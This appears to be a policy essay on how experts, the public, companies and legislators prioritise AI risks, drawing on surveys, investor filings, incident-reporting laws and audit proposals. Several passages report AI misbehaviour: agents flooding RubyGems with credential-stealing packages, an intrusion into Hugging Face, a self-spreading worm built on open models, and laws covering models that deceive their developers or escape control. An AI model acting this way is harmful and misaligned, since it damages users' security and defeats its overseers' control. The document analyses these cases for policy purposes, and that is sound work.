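1. Randomly assign people to read a harmful transcript, a report of the same case without quotations, an ordinary chatbot conversation, or an equally upsetting story that has nothing to do with AI.
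2. Ask everyone an open question about which AI problems the government should deal with. This has to come before any list of risks, since a list would remind people of failures they had overlooked.
3. Explain agents, recommender systems and automated decisions in a sentence each, and have people rate their concern about each one separately, so that all the ratings can rise or fall together.
4. Ask people to divide 100 hours of government inspectors' time between these problems, chatbots and subjects such as food safety. Extra hours for chatbots could then come from outside AI.
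5. Repeat the questions two weeks later, after showing some participants further transcripts.

Comparing the harmful transcript with the ordinary conversation would show whether the chatbot's failure changed concern about other AI risks. Comparing the transcript with the report would show whether the quotations mattered, and comparing it with the unrelated story would show whether any upsetting news had the same effect.

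Suppose the researchers want to detect a change of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and answers typically vary by about two points. With the same significance level and power as in the earlier example about eating disorders, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.2² ≈ 1,570 people

Four groups would need about 6,300 people in total, well below the number in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The researchers would have to recruit more than 6,300 to allow for people who drop out before the second survey.

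If people rated agents as less worrying after reading the harmful transcript, that would be evidence that people have a limited amount of worry. If their ratings stayed the same but they gave agents fewer hours, they would still be worried but would leave less time to act on it. If the ratings and hours both rose, chatbot scandals would be helping to draw attention to agents.

The public doesn't set a regulator's timetable, so researchers should also run the experiment with legislative staff. They could give each participant the same list of pending bills and a fixed number of hearing days, then see which bills participants drop from the schedule after reading the transcript.

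## Do priorities among AI risks follow expected harm or visibility?

Legislative staff who dropped other AI bills after reading a chatbot transcript would be making a mistake only if those bills mattered more. The usual way to compare risks is by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international standard that advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion.

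### Which risk should the next person work on?

Dividing effort proportionally sets the total effort for each risk, but to decide where one more person should work, an organisation also needs to know how easily it can reduce each risk and how many people already work on it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | 10% | 5% |
| **Deaths if it happens** | 10,000 | 4,000 |
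| **Expected deaths** | 1,000 | 200 |
| **People already working on it** | 100 | 4 |
| **Expected deaths that one more person prevents** | 1.5 | 6.7 |

The last row assumes that each doubling of staff removes 10% of the remaining expected deaths. One more person would increase the staff working on the larger risk by 1% but the staff working on the smaller risk by 25%, and so would prevent more than four times as many deaths by working on the smaller risk. This advantage lasts until about 16 people work on the smaller risk. If each doubling removed only 5% of the remaining expected deaths from the smaller risk, the next person to work on it would still prevent 3.3 deaths.

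A risk that gets few headlines is not necessarily a priority, since people may neglect it because nobody knows how to reduce it. Publicity can also attract enough people to a risk that the next person would be more useful elsewhere. If a chatbot scandal leads a company to hire 50 people to work on conversational harm, all 50 may be worth hiring, but the 51st may do more good testing agents.

### What 272 experts expect

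Saeri and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of AI risks by experts. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and can revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and had experience of research or practical work on AI risks. The survey had three rounds:

1. In September 2025, participants gave their first ratings and could explain them.
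2. In October, they saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their ratings.
3. In November, they repeated this with the October results. In all, 214 people completed every round.

The survey covered the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the catalogue that Allaham and colleagues used to classify news coverage. Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The third level, "substantial", meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. The fifth, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something such as democracy.

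These five risks had the highest average severity, on the assumption that nobody introduces new safeguards against AI risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design** | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| **Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems** | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| **Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% |
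| **Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits** | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| **False or misleading information** | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The first four risks have little to do with what chatbots say, while the fifth includes chatbots' factual errors. The order in the table means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth.

Average severity also differs from expected harm, because averaging treats every step on the scale as equally large. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people would be rated "substantial" and score 3. A risk with a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of killing just over a million people would score only 2.6, although its expected death toll is about 8,000 times as high.

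The probabilities may be too high. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Overestimates matter less for the ranking if participants exaggerated every risk to a similar degree.

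### Why does overreliance worry experts more than its severity suggests?

Participants also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, ranked eighth by this measure and 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the gap, since people were choosing among risks outside their own field and may have named whatever came to mind. This is plausible because the survey began within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI.

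But only respondents who considered themselves knowledgeable about overreliance rated its severity, whereas everyone could name it as a concern. Researchers could use the study's public data to compare those who rated its severity with those who did not. If salience explains the gap, overreliance should be a top concern mainly for the second group.

The severity scale may also have missed some of the harm. It covered ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but had no separate category for loneliness, mental illness or a weaker ability to think for oneself. An expert who worried about these harms could reasonably name overreliance as a top concern and still give it a low severity score.

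The category also covers much more than chatbots. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it as trusting or relying on AI in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, or to harm in critical situations. That includes a driver who trusts a driver-assistance system too much, while a chatbot that encourages self-harm fits better under "exposure to toxic content". The gap between eighth and 20th place is therefore a hint that salience affects experts, but it doesn't measure how much they exaggerate conversational harm.

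The rest of the list offers little evidence that experts prioritise risks that produce quotable failures. The misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was the most common concern, chosen by 26.8%. Power centralisation, which leaves no chatbot transcript to quote, came next with 23.5% and ranked fourth by severity.

The severity ratings may themselves be biased towards conspicuous harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that participants may have found it easier to imagine catastrophic-level harm from a security disaster than from a gradual social change. If so, experts underrated some of the structural risks, even though they gave power centralisation a high severity rating.

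The study did not measure how easily each risk could be reduced, so it can't show where an additional person should work. Participants did, however, rate the risks again assuming cost-effective safeguards. Their estimated chance of catastrophe then fell from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. Participants may consider competition easier to address, but they may also have had different safeguards in mind for each risk.

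### What the public worries about

Polling gives even less support to the idea that quotable chatbot failures determine what people fear. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) had the pollster YouGov ask 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms from AI. Of these respondents, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. An AI "going rogue" came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

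More than half of respondents worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, even though this harm develops slowly and has no typical transcript to illustrate it. Few of the worried respondents seem to have been describing their own experience. Only about a fifth of them said that losing access to AI would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

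*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller survey from October 2025, which asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and the use of AI by authoritarian governments ranked highest. Concentration of power ranked fifth and biased decisions tenth. Relationships with AI ranked 15th, ahead only of the concern that AI might suffer.

The same survey included an experiment in which about half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples, including people grieving for AI partners that had changed after an update. The longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which could be due to chance. This fits the weak evidence for the vividness effect, though a description is less striking than a real transcript that many people are discussing.

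Familiar worries also rank first in other polls. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI harmed privacy and 56% thought it harmed job creation. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026.

These rankings depend on what the pollsters ask. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans were highly concerned about AI causing a loss of human connection, about as many as were highly concerned about jobs. Respondents to the survey by Travis M. had treated "relationships with AI" as a minor problem, so the wording evidently matters. That survey also had no item for chatbots that encourage self-harm or for agents that make mistakes, so respondents couldn't rank either of them highly. The incomplete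 diagrams of the car had a similar effect.

The most common worries also aren't necessarily the ones people feel most strongly about. When YouGov interviewed Americans about AI, the most emotionally charged topic was misuse and harm prevention, which combined self-harm with violence and crime. Feelings like these may influence policy more than a ranking of the most common worries suggests. In Anthropic's poll, privacy and child safety were the only subjects on which a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role.

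### What companies disclose to investors

Companies' priorities are harder to observe, but companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks in their filings. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings in *Whose Risks Count?* to test which kinds of AI harm companies acknowledge. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and found 1,901 for which a company involved had published filings both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the MIT repository's types of risk, then checked whether the company had mentioned the incident's type.

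The filings mentioned the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information, unreliable software and security flaws. They did so for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of risk that includes the chatbot's threat. But it did not mention the type that includes the damage to Turkish media, either before or after the incident.

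Allmendinger and colleagues offer a better explanation for this pattern than a preference for quotable failures. The rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a harm matters to investors when someone can sue, impose a fine or stop buying the product. A society with weaker news media can't easily do any of these things. Some details fit this explanation better than one based on visibility. Disinformation campaigns can be very conspicuous, yet filings almost never covered that type of risk. Alphabet, Meta and Snap also mostly did not disclose the risk of overreliance on their chatbots, while Tesla warned about drivers relying on its driver-assistance systems.

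To check whether companies that mention more risks match more incidents by luck, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have warned in advance about 29% of the harms to society, but they had warned about only 1%.

Disclosure has improved for most other harms. In 2022, the filings never mentioned the type of risk involved in 68% of all incidents. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the warnings are usually general. Only about 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred to the particular product or harm, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The study leaves out companies that did not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

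Filings don't show how companies divide their safety testing between chatbots' replies and agents' actions. Anthropic's review of its security tests shows that the company tests agents extensively, but comparing the number of agent runs with the number of chat tests would be misleading because an agent run can take far longer than checking one reply. Companies could allow a better comparison by publishing how much staff time and computing power they use for each.

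### Mandatory reports of serious incidents

The most widely discussed remedy for hidden failures is a legal duty to report them. The EU's AI Act creates such duties in Articles 73 and 55. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
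- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A suicide to which a chatbot contributed could qualify, because the definition includes indirect harm. Hiring software that discriminates could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but only after someone discovered the discrimination.

The definition fits agents' errors poorly. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so the intrusion into Hugging Face might not have counted. The European Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face intrusion but did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds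 of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are narrower still. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty under these laws to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

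One teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot would probably not qualify under these laws either. The laws therefore favour catastrophes, which would be hard to hide even without a law, over conversational harm. New York's bill originally required broader reporting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but legislators removed this requirement when they aligned the bill with California's.

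The reports also contain little detail. The New York law requires a developer to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that members of the public can file reports too. Public reports help only with failures that outsiders can see.

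California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers events like the Hugging Face intrusion. LawAI proposes that developers report near-misses, as well as any escape from their controls or autonomous cyberattack, whether or not it does harm. It would also require reasonable efforts to detect incidents, because a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. These changes would reveal more agent errors, but not errors in feeds or loan decisions.

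Congress could override the three states' incident-reporting rules before they improve. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes a federal bill that would replace those rules with federal ones but leave in place state laws that protect minors.

Most governments have no rules on incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting and 78 cases where such a provision is missing. Australia and the United Kingdom each have more than 40 provisions on the AI subjects the paper covers, but only two on serious incidents.

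A rule limited to separate, serious events also repeats the skew it is supposed to correct. Suppose each of Michigan's roughly 34,000 wrong fraud accusations had cost the victim $1,000. The total would be about $34 million, but a rule covering only incidents that cost more than $1 million would produce no reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to report every incident, partly to catch harms that look insignificant individually. This would burden companies, as well as officials, who might have to read thousands of trivial reports to find a pattern.

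Regular totals would be more practical for this type of harm. Each year, a benefits agency could publish how many decisions its software made, how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. A sudden rise in successful appeals would be visible even if no single case was serious enough to report.

### Reports from companies that use AI

Rules for leading developers miss many failures because other companies deploy the models. Matias and Zhang argue that regulators should consider how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where it operates, instead of how much computing power was used to train it. They cite research from June 2026 in which models that anyone can run on their own computer powered a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted as it spread. The developer of such a model would not see the worm's activity.

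Companies that only use AI may pay less attention to its risks than companies that supply it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents with systems they supplied, but before only 24% of incidents with systems they only used. The users may instead have relied on general warnings about faulty products, which the study did not count.

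Reports from these companies could reveal an agent that altered a customer's payment or a hiring tool that rejected every applicant from one university, but they wouldn't reveal 12 rows missing from a spreadsheet if nobody had noticed.

Reporting also has to be easy, since a small business has little to gain from describing its own mistakes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a system for sending one form to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once. Its designers compared 12 existing reporting schemes and consulted 49 experts. A shared form would also make reports easier to compare, but companies could still choose not to submit them.

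### Access to platform data

Researchers need a platform's data to detect whether its feed has slightly raised the rate of eating disorders, because no incident report would show this. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

Records of what people saw and clicked would show which posts the ranking promotes and to whom. They wouldn't prove that the posts caused harm, since teenagers who already have an eating disorder may look for videos about dieting. The most useful data would come from the randomised tests that platforms already run. Researchers would also need users' permission to link those tests to a health survey.

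Linking health information to browsing history risks a loss of privacy, the harm that most voters in the Fox News poll associated with AI. Researchers could reduce the risk by analysing the data on a secure computer that releases only totals.

### Audits across many employers

Correlated failures take much less testing to detect. Suppose auditors write 100 fictional applications from clearly qualified people and send each one to the same ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. Almost certainly none of the 100 will receive ten rejections if the employers judge independently, but about 30 will if they all use the same model, so these 1,000 submissions would be enough to tell the difference.

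Human recruiters can share a prejudice too, so auditors would also need to know which vendor each employer uses. They could then check whether applicants rejected by one of a vendor's customers fare equally badly with the others. Employers may object to spending time on invented applicants, and some professions are so small that recruiters would notice that the applicants aren't real.

Publishing audit results can lead to improvements. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which AI companies narrowed their systems' accuracy gaps between groups after an independent audit made them public.

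### Surveys of people and decisions

Most of these remedies still depend on someone knowing where to look. A prevalence survey asks a random sample of people whether something happened to them, whether or not they complained or spoke to a reporter. It could ask about harmful chatbot conversations, advice that people regret following, and times when a chatbot helped. It would also supply the exposure figures that Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate from scattered sources.

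Measuring rare harms would require large surveys. If a harm affects one person in 1,000, a survey of 10,000 people will find about ten cases, and the true number per 10,000 could plausibly be anywhere from five to 18. People may also be reluctant to describe a crisis to a stranger, and those who died cannot answer. People cannot report a failure they never recognised, such as flattery that felt like good advice or a credit score that was slightly too low.

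Investigators can estimate the error rate of automated decisions by having experts check a random sample. In Michigan, a sample of 400 automated fraud findings would have been enough to estimate the 85% error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The state could have checked that many in the first months, before it had accused most of the victims.
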